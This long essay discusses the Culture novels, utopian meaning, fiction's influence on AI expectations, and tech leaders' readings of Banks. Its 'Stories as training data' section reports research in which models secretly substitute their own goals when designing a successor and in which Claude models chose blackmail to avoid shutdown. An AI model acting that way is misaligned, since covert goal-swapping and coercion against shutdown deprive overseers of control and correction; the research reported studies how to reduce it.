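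One of Heath's readers objected that almost every society tries to spread its ideas, so almost every society is a bit like the Borg. Heath's claim that the Culture exists only to reproduce itself also fits badly with its policy of leaving some civilisations alone as a control group. But his account of the motive agrees with what Banks wrote, and it implies that the Culture's need for meaning endangers its neighbours. Jacobs reached much the same conclusion, writing that "Utopia requires enemies". He compared Special Circumstances to the child in Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", in which a whole city's happiness depends on that child's misery in a locked closet. He suggested that the citizens may be happier because they know about the child.

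Banks accepted part of this. He told Roberts that at its worst the Culture is like the lady of the manor taking baskets of bread to the villagers, but that this is "still better than nothing". He added that the lady's family may have helped to make the villagers poor, while the Culture did not cause the troubles it tries to relieve. This is a fair defence of the help the Culture gives, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky, who was asking about the Culture itself.

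### Concert tickets and mountains

People might live well with just games, art and friendship, without doing good works. In *Look to Windward*, as one of Yudkowsky's commenters recalled, the composer Ziller asks a Mind whether it could write music like his. The Mind says it could, but that this takes nothing away from him. People still climb mountains when they could fly to the top. Another commenter observed that people still play chess, long after computers became better at it. Banks told Roberts that people in the Culture make art because they enjoy it, not to prove how brilliant they are, since they know almost any Mind could do it better.

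Jacobs found a scene in the same novel in which something is still scarce. Ziller is to give a concert, and anyone on the Orbital can experience it in a simulation so realistic that its designers have to add reminders that it isn't real. People still want to be there in person. They trade favors for seats, inviting people they can't stand to dinner and even agreeing to go camping. The local Mind is amused to see them reinventing money. Jacobs concludes that no society can get rid of scarcity altogether. Even in the Culture, only one player can win a game, and people can want someone who doesn't want them, as Gurgeh does for much of *The Player of Games*.

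Jacobs counts these as cracks in the utopia, but they also help to answer Yudkowsky, because people may be useless to the Minds and still need one another. A Mind can compose better than Ziller, but the audience wants to be in the room with Ziller himself. The woman Gurgeh wants could give him something that no Mind could.

### Deep Utopia

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) goes further than Banks. He imagines a "solved world", in which nobody's effort is necessary for any practical purpose and people can redesign their own nature. In a review of the book, Hammerton (2024) explains the difference between two kinds of redundancy. In the shallow kind, machines do all the jobs, and Bostrom thinks a culture that taught people to use their leisure well could cope. In the deep kind, even self-improvement is pointless, because tiny robots exercise your body while you sleep and a machine edits new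 knowledge into your brain. By this standard the Culture is only partly solved, since Gurgeh had to spend a long voyage learning to play Azad.

In an interview on Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compared practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them a shape. Without it, people might turn into "contented pleasure blobs". He then described what could give life a shape again:

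- Pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly, perhaps because they have never felt the kinds that would be available.
- Pleasure in something worthwhile, such as beauty or understanding.
- Artificial purposes, like those in golf, where the rules forbid you to carry the ball to the hole.
- Natural purposes, which arise when somebody you care about wants you in particular to do something.
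- "Quiet" values, such as honouring one's ancestors, which urgent needs now hide as daylight hides the stars.

Natural purposes matter most here, because a machine can't take them over. If a friend wants you to speak at her wedding, a better speech by an AI won't give her what she wants. A tradition may also end if the people who keep it send robots to perform the rituals.

Scott Alexander, in *Book Review*, found some of this contrived. One person could promise to be miserable unless another climbs Everest, which would give the other a reason to climb, but only because they had arranged it. He preferred the example of playing in a match that your community cares about, but he doubted that sport would survive. If a computer could work out from your genes and training exactly how much you will be able to lift in two years, there would be little point in holding a weightlifting contest.

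He was most taken with Bostrom's brief suggestion of zones where utopia is suspended and a climber who falls really dies. *David Udell's Shortform* explains why such reserves may not work. If the machines leave an evil for you to fight, or withhold a proof so that you can find it, your success is no longer the practical help or the discovery you wanted it to be. Udell thinks meaning could survive if people judged their actions by what they do for their own small part of the culture.

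Philosophers disagree about whether people could live meaningful lives in a utopia. Hammerton reports that on Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which nobody in a utopia can do. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating what is good isn't enough, and offers a theory on which it can be. Hammerton thinks this shows that at least one plausible theory allows meaningful lives in utopia, but that Bostrom doesn't defend it against its rivals. Bostrom also doesn't explain how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of meaning.

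Whether a person could live well among kind Minds therefore depends largely on what they mean by being needed. Those who want to be needed by friends and family could, as long as those friends don't come to prefer artificial company, as Bostrom thinks some people will. But even with plenty of concerts and other entertainment, people could not live well if they wanted the fate of the world to depend partly on human effort.

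Alexander noticed that one kind of work, politics, might satisfy both. Bostrom hardly discusses it. Suppose a climber in one of the suspended zones falls into a crevasse, changes her mind, and screams for rescue. Somebody has to decide whether the machines should save her. However rich people were, they would have to settle questions like this through politics, and the answers would matter. But this would be real work only if the Minds let people decide and abided by decisions that the Minds thought were wrong.

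## Can fiction distort what people expect of AI?

Fourteen months before he wrote about the Culture in 2008, Yudkowsky argued that novels and films are a bad guide to what will happen, and that they mislead even people who don't believe them. When he wrote about the Culture, he was asking whether people should want to live there. A novel can help with that question even if nothing like it will ever happen.

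Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that fiction can distort what people expect of AI in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, a post now on the website Read the Sequences. He wrote that more than half the time, when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, people immediately mentioned the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He called this generalising from fictional evidence, which means treating an event in a story, knowingly or not, as evidence about the real world.

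### Why a story is not a forecast

A novelist has to decide what happens, even where a forecaster would admit to being unsure. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a parody in which a hero creeps through an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword (30% probability), an iron crowbar (20%) or a black discus (45%). Nobody would read a whole novel written this way, so every story contains many guesses, made to suit the plot or add colour. A short label such as "the Matrix" makes all these guesses look like a single idea.

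He also thought that stories make people start in the wrong place, and he explained this in terms of bits of evidence. Each bit halves the number of possibilities, so picking out one future from 2<sup>100</sup> equally likely ones takes 100 bits. Someone with 98 bits has narrowed the field to four and needs only two more. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to find the few possibilities that deserve attention. A person who begins by asking whether AIs will keep us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has taken that possibility from a film without the evidence needed to single it out.

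The 100-bit figure is only an illustration, since nobody can count possible futures. But the point applies to people who reject the film as well as to those who believe it. Someone who argues that AI will not be like *The Matrix* is still thinking about robot armies and who would win, and is less likely to ask how many kinds of mind engineers could build or how much depends on the design of the first one. Journalists used to ask Yudkowsky whether the future would be like the film *2001* or the film *A.I.*, and a commenter on a copy of the essay said the answer is simply no.

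When Yudkowsky said "Suppose we build a very smart AI", people would ask whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if they were citing a historical event. He knew that audiences don't take films for prophecies. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date on which machines start a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films.

Yudkowsky had also caught himself treating Vinge's fiction as evidence. In a discussion of the intelligence explosion, somebody argued that Vinge did not expect links between brains and computers to make people much cleverer. They cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in *Marooned in Realtime* who comes from later in history than the other travellers but does not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was arguing about a fictional character as if he were real.

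He concluded that readers could say only that Vinge had chosen to write Tunç that way, for reasons that might or might not include his best forecast. The same caution makes sense for any novel. If the author knows the subject, his story is weak evidence, and a direct statement of what he expects is better evidence. Banks thought AI was probably inevitable but that a civilisation like the Culture was "vanishingly unlikely", so readers who take the Culture as his prediction are mistaken about what he expected.

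The argument also applies to forecasts. A forecaster who writes a detailed scenario, with dates and named companies, has to choose one version of events just as a novelist does, but can at least note how likely each part is.

### Good-story bias

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, had already suggested that stories might give people a "good-story bias". If people judge a future partly by how familiar it seems, and much of what they hear about the future comes from films and novels, they will overestimate the chance of anything that makes a good story. His example was a film in which humanity goes extinct without warning and with nobody to take its place. Such an extinction might be much more probable than heroes fighting off an army of robots, but it "wouldn't be much fun to watch". Few people make such films, so the possibility comes to seem far-fetched.

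Bostrom's remedy was to give more credence to boring possibilities and less to dramatic ones. He thought this would change which disasters people worry about and might also raise their estimate of the overall chance of disaster.

He offered the bias as a supposition and did not measure it, so it is hard to know how much to correct for it. It is also unclear whether the correction should make people more hopeful or more worried. Sudden extinction makes a poor film, but so does a future in which AI becomes as ordinary as electricity and most people are somewhat better off, so correcting for the bias would make both seem more likely. An exciting book about a particular future is not evidence for or against that future.

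The bias also affects how readers picture a good future. Banks's readers see far more of the Culture's spies and wars than of an ordinary week on an Orbital, and Vinge's readers remember one Power, the Blight, rather than the many that ignore people.

### Six features of the Culture

Simple arithmetic shows why a detailed future is less likely than it feels. The Culture combines at least six features that do not have to occur together. If each had a 70% chance, given that all the earlier ones had come true, the chance of all six would be about 12%. The 70% figure is invented for illustration and is probably too high for some of the features.

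| Feature | Chance of this and everything above it |
|---|---|
| People build superintelligent machines | 70% |
| The first of these machines care about people | 49% |
| Their successors go on caring | 34% |
| Everyone shares in the wealth they produce | 24% |
| The machines leave people free to live as they like | 17% |
| Most people choose to stay more or less human | 12% |

The last figure is 0.7<sup>6</sup>, or about 0.118. A reader who finds each feature of the Culture fairly likely should still consider all of them together unlikely.

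The result depends heavily on the probability assumed for each step. At 90% per step the total is 53%, and at 50% it is under 2%. The condition "given the earlier ones" also matters, because some of these features support each other. Machines that really care about people would probably share what they make, so the chance of that step might be well above 70%. Pressman's estimate about AIs that replace humanity had a similar problem.

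The remaining 88% includes futures that aren't bad, such as those in which people happily turn themselves into Minds, or in which nobody builds a superintelligence and life goes on. The same arithmetic makes detailed stories of doom unlikely too. The Blight, for example, requires an ancient archive, a trap inside it and researchers who follow the instructions. A general claim, such as that a superintelligence might escape its makers' control, is much more likely to be true than any one story about how it happens. But a critic can make almost anything look improbable by listing enough steps, especially by ignoring other routes to the same result.

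### Anchors and plausible details

Yudkowsky was partly relying on experiments by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they described spinning a wheel of fortune in front of people, asking whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asking for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel landed on 10 and 45% when it landed on 65. Everyone could see that the number came from a wheel, but it still influenced their answers, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

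When Richard Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated thirteen psychological findings with more than 6,000 people in the Many Labs project, anchoring was among the strongest effects. But Yudkowsky also relied on priming, writing that a glimpse of a single word could strongly affect people's estimates of probability. Klein and colleagues tested two kinds of priming, with pictures of a flag and of money, and found no good evidence for either.

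Participants in anchoring experiments usually estimate a number, but most novels about AI don't give readers a number to start from, except sometimes a date. Asimov set "The Evitable Conflict" in 2052, and a reader guessing when machines will run the economy might start from that year. The claim that the Culture "anchors" people's ideas of a good future is an argument by analogy. It may be right, but the wheel-of-fortune experiment doesn't prove it.

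Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments is closer to Yudkowsky's worry. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) reports a test of 115 participants, mostly professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second outcome can't be more likely, because every case of it is also a case of the first. Yet the average estimate was 0.47% for the second and 0.14% for the first.

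The invasion made the break in relations easier to believe because it supplied a reason. Novelists routinely supply such reasons. "Machines will look after everyone" sounds naive, but it may sound more reasonable once Banks has explained that factories don't need conscious computers and that the Minds enjoy human company. Each added explanation makes the description more specific and so less likely to be true.

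This is good evidence that experts can make the mistake when they forecast. It is weaker evidence about people who read novels for pleasure, because nobody asks them for a probability and they know the author made the story up.

### False facts in stories

Other psychologists have tested whether people learn falsehoods from fiction. In *Learning Facts from Fiction*, Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger (2003) gave people short stories in which characters made claims about the world, some of them false. On a later general-knowledge test, readers repeated some of the errors, and many thought they had known them as facts before the experiment. Marsh and Lisa Fazio (2006) found that warning readers about errors made no difference. Readers repeated fewer errors, but still some, when they had to press a key each time they noticed one in the story.

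Fiction's influence on beliefs can also grow after reading. Markus Appel and Tobias Richter (2007) gave 81 people either a story containing false claims about the real world or a control story. The false claims had more effect two weeks later than immediately after reading. One explanation is that people remember a claim longer than its source.

Readers take errors from stories because they expect authors to get the ordinary background right. They know that the talking ships in *Excession* are invented, so these results don't mean that readers will come to believe in such ships. Readers are more likely to accept general claims about how minds work without question. The Culture novels contain several, including that cruelty goes with stupidity and that AIs take after the society that made them. A reader might absorb one of these and later remember it as common sense.

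Readers also can't check such claims against experience. Deborah Prentice, Richard Gerrig and Daniel Bailis (1997) gave students at Yale and Princeton a story containing unsupported claims, set either at their own university or at the other one. The story changed students' beliefs only when it was set at the other university, perhaps because they read more critically about a place they knew. If so, stories about superintelligence should be especially persuasive, because no reader has experience of it. But when Christian Wheeler, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (1999) repeated the experiment, they again found that stories changed beliefs, but found no evidence that the setting mattered.

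### What people say about AI

In 2019 Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of the University of Cambridge sorted some 300 works of fiction and non-fiction about intelligent machines into four hopes and four fears. The hopes were for much longer lives, freedom from work, the satisfaction of every desire, and power over others. The matching fears were of losing one's humanity, becoming unnecessary, preferring machines to other people, and a machine revolt. The Culture fulfils most of the hopes. Horza complains that machines have made its people an evolutionary dead end, which is mainly the fear of becoming unnecessary.

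With Kate Coughlan, they then asked a representative sample of the British public about all eight, and published the results in *"Scary Robots"* (2019). Only two, easier lives and longer ones, made people more excited than concerned. A quarter of respondents thought that AI meant robots. The survey predates ChatGPT and is now mainly of historical interest. It showed that the public shared the fears found in stories, but not that the stories had caused them, since people have good reasons to fear losing their jobs regardless of the fiction they know.

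Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, looked more closely at how people use stories. They interviewed 60 students in Budapest who were not studying science or technology. Half were interviewed in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, and half in 2024 and 2025. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, however unlikely, and asked separately what they expected to happen.

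Students readily described bad futures. Many named *Terminator*, *The Matrix* or the television series *Black Mirror*, and about a third used a title as shorthand, assuming the interviewer would know what they meant. Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without prompting. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Eight said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had mentioned it.

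The good futures students described were vaguer and closer to the present, with better healthcare, smart homes and robots that wash the dishes. Very few students could name a film as an example.

Most of the students did not expect the bad futures to happen, at least for another 100 or 200 years. They thought films contained some truth but exaggerated it. Only two regarded science fiction as highly realistic, and six as entirely unrealistic. A few had become more favourable to AI because they thought the films were unfair to it.

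The study partly supports Yudkowsky. Films supplied the first picture that came to the students' minds, even if they did not believe the films or had not seen them. But the typical student then toned that picture down, so the films did not determine what the students expected. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary good sense about films, and interviews can't distinguish the two. Students in the later group relied less on science fiction because they had used real AI systems and could reason from those. Sixty students from one city can't represent the public, and they talked mostly about films, so the study provides little evidence about people who have read the Culture novels.

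### Do the stories cause the expectations?

Surveys often find that people who consume more science fiction have different views about technology. But people who already like the idea of intelligent machines probably choose more books about them. Individual testimony has the same problem. AI executives who credit Banks for their hopes may have enjoyed his novels because they already had those hopes.

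In an article for the political-science website Good Authority, researchers who studied American attitudes to "killer robots" doubted that films explained much of the public opposition to these weapons. People mostly gave philosophical, moral and tactical reasons. The researchers thought that stories might affect views on foreign policy only after "a deep immersion in science fiction", and not through passing references to *Terminator*. If this is right, novels could have influenced the small group who first discussed the Singularity more than films influence everyone else. But people who immerse themselves in science fiction differ from others in many ways, so this comparison can't prove that the fiction shaped their views.

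To test whether fiction affects how people react to robots, Martina Mara and Markus Appel (2015) randomly assigned 75 people to read a science-fiction story, a factual leaflet, or nothing before meeting a humanlike robot. Those who read the story found the robot less eerie than the others did. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues argue that science fiction gives meaning to new technologies that would otherwise be disconcerting. On this account, a story can make a machine more acceptable, but feeling at ease with a robot is very different from expecting superintelligence to be kind.

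A good experiment also needs the right comparison. PsyPost describes two experiments, with nearly 1,000 people in all, in which some participants read about people fleeing an asteroid and others read about people fleeing a wildfire. Because the plots were similar, the researchers could test the effect of the science fiction itself. They studied awe and solidarity with humanity, not AI. A similar test of expectations about AI might give half the participants *The Player of Games* and the other half a novel of the same length without AI, then ask them all months later how likely they think a kind superintelligence is.

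*The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) calls for more experiments of roughly this type. It proposes simulating future technologies, assigning people to controlled variations, and measuring their reactions. It acknowledges serious threats to the validity of such experiments, since people may not behave in a simulated future as they would in a real one.

The evidence on AI is modest so far. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction* (2026), a Hungarian review of English-language research up to 2025, concludes that science fiction gives people a frame of reference for thinking about AI, but its effects on the public are complex and depend heavily on context.

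### Stories as training data

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, including science fiction, so stories might change how AI behaves as well as what people expect of it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training four fairly small models from scratch and varying only the text about AI. They then gave each model thousands of choices between a good action and a bad one. In one, an AI designing its successor can give it the developers' goals or secretly substitute its own.

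| Text about AI in the training data | Bad choices in situations like those in the added documents | Bad choices in other situations |
|---|---|---|
| The usual amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents made up only about 1% of the training text, but the hopeful ones had a large effect that carried over to new situations. The grim ones had a small effect that did not carry over. The researchers then trained all four models further in how to behave, which weakened these effects but did not remove the benefit of the hopeful text. With instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on extra hopeful text made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on the usual text. The model trained on extra grim text also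 did better than the one trained on the usual text, so the grim text was no longer causing additional harm.

These documents included research papers, news articles and textbook chapters as well as science fiction, so the experiment does not show the effect of stories alone. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested stories more directly. Anthropic's Claude models had sometimes chosen blackmail in a test where an engineer was about to shut them down. The paper's researchers, who work at Anthropic, suspected that the model was treating the test as the start of a dramatic story and acting the way it had learned AIs act in such stories.

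Researchers trained models on fictional stories about AIs that behave well, and bad behaviour in tests fell significantly, even though none of the stories was written to address blackmail. In another experiment, they combined stories with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. They don't know whether any story about a kind AI would have the same effect, or whether it helps to describe the character's reasoning and emotions, as many of their stories did.

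Kutasov and colleagues think the model "most likely" learned its bad expectations from science fiction. Their experiments show that good stories help, but they did not test whether removing the science fiction would fix the problem. If they are right, Banks's novels might be useful as training text even though they are a poor forecast. They would be only part of the solution, since Kutasov and colleagues say these methods can't replace the rest of a model's training.

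### What stories are good for

Some critics thought Singularity writers were in no position to warn anyone about fiction. In January 2008, three months after Yudkowsky's essay, Fehlinger complained that they had turned against science fiction. According to *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue*, he suspected "sour grapes", because the leading science-fiction authors had not taken the futurists seriously. Dale Carrico, who wrote the blog, added that futurists were competing with novelists for the same readers, and that many of their scenarios were science fiction without characters or plot.

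Yudkowsky replied in the comments that his essay had considered the standard arguments for using fiction to visualise the future. His motives don't affect whether the argument is sound. But Fehlinger was right about the history, since the extropians had taken their word for superintelligences from Vinge and used novels as labels for possible futures. Yudkowsky kept writing about novels too, but his later essay on the Culture was consistent with his rule because he used the books to work out what he valued, not to predict anything. In practice, these two uses of fiction are easy to confuse. Someone who spends an hour deciding whether they would like to live with Minds may start to think that Minds are one of the main possibilities.

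The students in Vicsek and Pinter's interviews had no stories of good futures to draw on, and most described better versions of a robot vacuum cleaner instead of inventing something original. This suggests that Yudkowsky was wrong to think that the worst effect of other people's stories was to stop readers from using their own imaginations. Vicsek and Pinter conclude that people need more detailed pictures of good futures, and more than one, so that they can argue about which they want. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI and other technologies, has run a contest for stories set in a plausible and positive 2045.

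Stories can also widen the range of dangers people consider. *Friendship Is Optimal* draws attention to a class of mistakes in which the builders get an AI's goal almost right and can never change it, though the story doesn't make its particular future, full of ponies, any more likely.

A novelist who describes daily life in detail also has to answer questions that a slogan like "friendly AI will look after us" leaves open. Banks had to decide who controls the ships, what happens to murderers and whether anyone can refuse to have a Mind watch them. Such details make a story a bad forecast, but they also make its assumptions easier to see. Critics could then find gaps, such as the missing history of the first Minds.

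The most practical use of fiction is to warn people. Matt Hancock, Britain's health secretary during the Covid pandemic, said that the film *Contagion* had alerted him to the likely scramble for vaccines, though it was not his main source of advice. The film helped by making him think early about a problem that he could then check with experts.

But a famous story can also make a real danger easier to dismiss. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute says in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that when the group first talked about the risks of AI, every article about its work had a Terminator in it. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may reject a serious concern because it sounds like the plot of a film. Doing so also mistakes fiction for evidence, since a story can't show whether something will happen.

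One way to avoid both mistakes is to restate the warning without the story and see whether it still makes sense. For example, relying on a machine for all information about itself would be just as dangerous if Vinge had never written a novel, whereas "Remember the Blight" only refers to the story and is not an argument.

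## What do today's AI leaders take from the Culture?

The extropians who argued about the Culture in the 1990s could not build it, but some of Banks's admirers now run companies that are trying to build superintelligence, so their reading of him may have practical consequences. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, by the literary scholars Boucher and McAvan (2026), collects many of their remarks. Some of these men took a name from Banks or found a favourite novel in his work, and others took from him a picture of where AI should lead. Only Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, used a Culture novel to make an argument.

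### Names, favourites and goals

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, called Banks "a huge personal favourite" in connection with a television adaptation of the Culture novels that Amazon later cancelled. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, chose *The Player of Games* in 2015 for "A Year of Books", his public reading list. These examples show the two men's taste in fiction, but not how either expects AI to turn out.

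Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called the series "brilliant" and "formative", singled out *Consider Phlebas* and *The Player of Games*, and described the Culture as "the best picture of a post-AGI future", meaning life after AI matches human abilities in general. In a 2020 podcast he said that the books showed the universe after humanity "has built AI and co-exists with it". Banks gave him a picture of the goal, but the novels begin after AI has been built successfully and leave out the work of building it, which Hassabis's company is still doing.

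Elon Musk has borrowed from the Culture most freely. His family office is called Excession, after one of the novels. SpaceX lands rockets on two floating platforms named *Just Read the Instructions* and *Of Course I Still Love You*, after ships in *The Player of Games*. Boucher and McAvan mistakenly describe these as rockets named after ships in *Excession*. Musk has also used Banks's term "neural lace" for a link between brain and computer, which his company Neuralink is trying to make. In 2018 he described himself as "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks". In a 2023 conversation with Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, he called the Culture books "by far the best envisioning of an AI future".

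In July 2026, Musk told *The Economist* about a similar future. The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Elon’s Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong*, writes that Musk explicitly acknowledged taking his ideas about AI from Banks. The remarks Ferguson quotes do not name Banks, but they sound a lot like him. Musk said that robots would produce more than people could consume, so nobody would need money, and that work would become optional, like growing your own vegetables when you could buy them. Banks had written that people in the Culture treat supervising factories much like a hobby.

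Musk and Banks differed over how much of this would happen. "People don't realise that what I'm saying will come to pass," Musk said, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*. Banks thought a civilisation like the Culture was "vanishingly unlikely", and he did not think plenty alone would produce one, since robots could make vast quantities of goods for whoever owned them.

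Ferguson rejects the forecast. He thinks AI is very unlikely to create limitless abundance or to have priorities that match those of many different species. He also says he would bet against a prophet with Banks's socialist and Scottish nationalist politics. The first two objections deserve an answer, but Banks's views on Scotland don't help predict whether AI will be kind.

In the summary at the top of their paper, Boucher and McAvan list Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among those who have declared a preference for Banks. In the paper itself, they say only that commentators regularly associate OpenAI's plans with the Culture, and they quote nothing from Altman about the books. The Culture handed its future over to AI long ago, but in November 2026 Altman called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea", as Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing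 human control over to AI*.

| Person | What he said or did | What Banks supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Bezos | Called Banks a personal favourite | A favourite read |
| Zuckerberg | Chose *The Player of Games* for his reading list | A favourite read |
| Hassabis | Called the Culture the best picture of life after human-level AI | A picture of the goal |
| Musk | Took names from the books, recommended them and called them the best vision of an AI future | Names, favourite reads and a picture of the goal |
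| Amodei | Used *The Player of Games* to explain why good values win | An argument, and part of a picture of the goal |
| Altman | Boucher and McAvan quote no remark of his about Banks | Only a link that commentators make |

The industry has no single favourite author. Musk has also recommended Robert Heinlein and Kim Stanley Robinson, and the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen prefer Tolkien. A list of executives who like Banks also leaves out everyone who has never mentioned him.

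### "Machines of Loving Grace"

In October 2024 Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, described how AI might improve the world if everything went right. He begins by explaining that he had seldom written about this before, partly because of "sci-fi" baggage. The few people who discuss radical futures tend to write about uploaded minds and space exploration, and he thinks the tone makes others take them less seriously. He objects that the tone brings in unstated assumptions about which future is desirable, and that the result can read like "a fantasy for a narrow subculture". He does not say that such technologies are unlikely.

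Yudkowsky had warned that stories distort what people expect to happen. Amodei worried more that stories come with assumptions about what people should want, which put off anyone who wants something else.

Dario Amodei mostly avoids science fiction in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and asks what they could achieve in five to ten years for physical health, mental health, poverty, government and work. He rejects the idea of a Singularity that transforms the world in seconds or days, because experiments take time, hardware is slow to build, and people and laws change slowly. He does borrow from fiction when he suggests that a future economy might run on "Whuffie points", the reputation currency in a Cory Doctorow novel. The essay's title comes from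 a Richard Brautigan poem in which machines watch over everyone.

Then he turns to *The Player of Games*. In a footnote he admits that he is breaking his own rule and defends himself by calling science fiction "one of our only sources of expansive thought experiments about the future".

Amodei says that the Culture's principles are "not unlike" the ones in his essay. The game of Azad is so complex that players' strategies reflect their politics, so when Gurgeh beats the emperor, he shows that the Culture's values can win even in a game that a ruthless society designed. Amodei thinks they would win outside the novel too, because basic moral intuitions accumulate in a way that destructive impulses often don't. For example, almost everyone agrees that children should not die of preventable diseases. It is a short step from there to saying that this applies to everyone's children, and another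 to working together to prevent these deaths. Similarly, people who agree that attackers deserve punishment will probably also agree that punishments should be consistent. Amodei argues that such intuitions eventually lead to the rule of law and democracy. He calls this at least a "statistical tendency", which AI could speed up.

### Did the Culture's values win?

Gurgeh's victory is not evidence for this, because Banks designed the game and chose the winner. Amodei's next example, a post by Scott Alexander, is also a story, as the investor Albert Wenger points out in *machina deus*. But the argument about shared intuitions does not depend on either story.

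An earlier part of Amodei's essay gives a reason to doubt that these values win on their merits. He sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy, because it could also improve an autocrat's propaganda and surveillance, and he calls the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". He proposes that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority while keeping advanced chips from its rivals. Values that won by being hard to argue with would not need such a head start. Amodei could reply that they win in the long run, if the societies that hold them survive until then. That reply is consistent, but it makes the outcome depend on power as well as values.

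The novel has the same complication, and Amodei leaves it out. Gurgeh does beat the emperor by playing as the Culture would. But he is there only because Special Circumstances, the Culture's secret service, had him blackmailed, and he survives because a disguised drone protects him. A reader could just as easily conclude that the Culture's values win when a far stronger civilisation promotes them covertly. Amodei lists "autonomy" among the intuitions that make these values succeed, yet the Minds, which his essay's account of the book does not mention, allowed Gurgeh very little of it.

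Amodei's own proposals also differ from the Culture's arrangements. He hopes for the rule of law, whereas the Culture has no laws in the ordinary sense. Banks believed in economic planning, but Amodei doubts that even a very capable AI could plan an economy, which he compares to a chaotic physical system. He adds that governments should not hand economic policy to such an AI "even if it could do so". He shares values with Banks, such as fairness, cooperation and curiosity, but does not share his form of government.

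Amodei comes closest to Banks on the subject of meaning. He thinks a task does not become pointless just because an AI could do it better. He might spend a day trying to cycle up a mountain faster, and it doesn't bother him that someone else is much better at it. He expects meaning to come mostly from other people. He is less sure how people will make a living once AI can do everything cheaply. One possibility he lists is an economy of AI systems that gives resources to humans based on what the AIs think is worth rewarding, a judgement "ultimately derived from human values". He says all the possibilities he lists have many potential problems.

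In his essay, Amodei says that the Culture's values win because of accumulated moral decisions, and that AI would only bring the result sooner. The critics Boucher and McAvan read more of the Culture into the essay than is there when they write that, for Amodei, these values win because the Culture uses AI to cut short competition and violence.

Wenger sees "a deep longing for a submission to gods" in Amodei's essay. He cites its title, the phrase "transcendent beauty" in its last lines, and the benevolent machines that rule the society Amodei praises. But Amodei warns near the start that it is dangerous to see practical goals in religious terms, and he criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets. Wenger argues more convincingly that readers who don't know the novels would think the passage was only about values. It praises the Culture without mentioning that machines run it, which is what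 most worries the Culture's critics.

Amodei turned to science fiction again in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a later essay about the risks of AI. It opens with a scene from the film *Contact* in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilisation how it survived its "technological adolescence" without destroying itself. Amodei writes that he wishes we had the aliens' answer. He uses fiction more carefully here, taking a question from it rather than a result. The Culture novels don't answer that question, because Banks never worked out how the Culture got through that stage.

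### Special Circumstances as an excuse

Boucher and McAvan focus more on how Banks's novels serve the executives than on whether the executives have understood them. They argue that AI companies offer the public a bargain in which AI will disrupt society and take over much of the work of educated professionals in the near future, then bring abundance later. The companies need to make the first stage acceptable, and the Culture helps by providing an attractive, respectable picture of the second.

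Special Circumstances is central to their case. It does things that the rest of the Culture would find shameful, to protect or spread the Culture's values. They compare this to a "state of exception", an idea from the German jurist Carl Schmitt, in which a ruler suspends the normal rules to deal with an emergency. They think a reader who misses the novels' irony could conclude that manipulation is legitimate if the ends are good.

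They find the irony in *Excession*. The Culture tricks the Affront, a cruel and less advanced species, into a war. Meanwhile it meets an object from a far more advanced civilisation, which judges the Culture unready for further contact and leaves, rather than treating it as the Culture treats the Affront. A careless reader may miss this contrast and conclude that each civilisation is entitled to manipulate those less advanced.

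The paper connects this to a way of adding up value. It takes a figure of 10<sup>58</sup> possible future digital lives from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and compares it with the roughly 10<sup>10</sup> people who will be alive in the middle of this century:

10<sup>10</sup> ÷ 10<sup>58</sup> = 1 ÷ 10<sup>48</sup>

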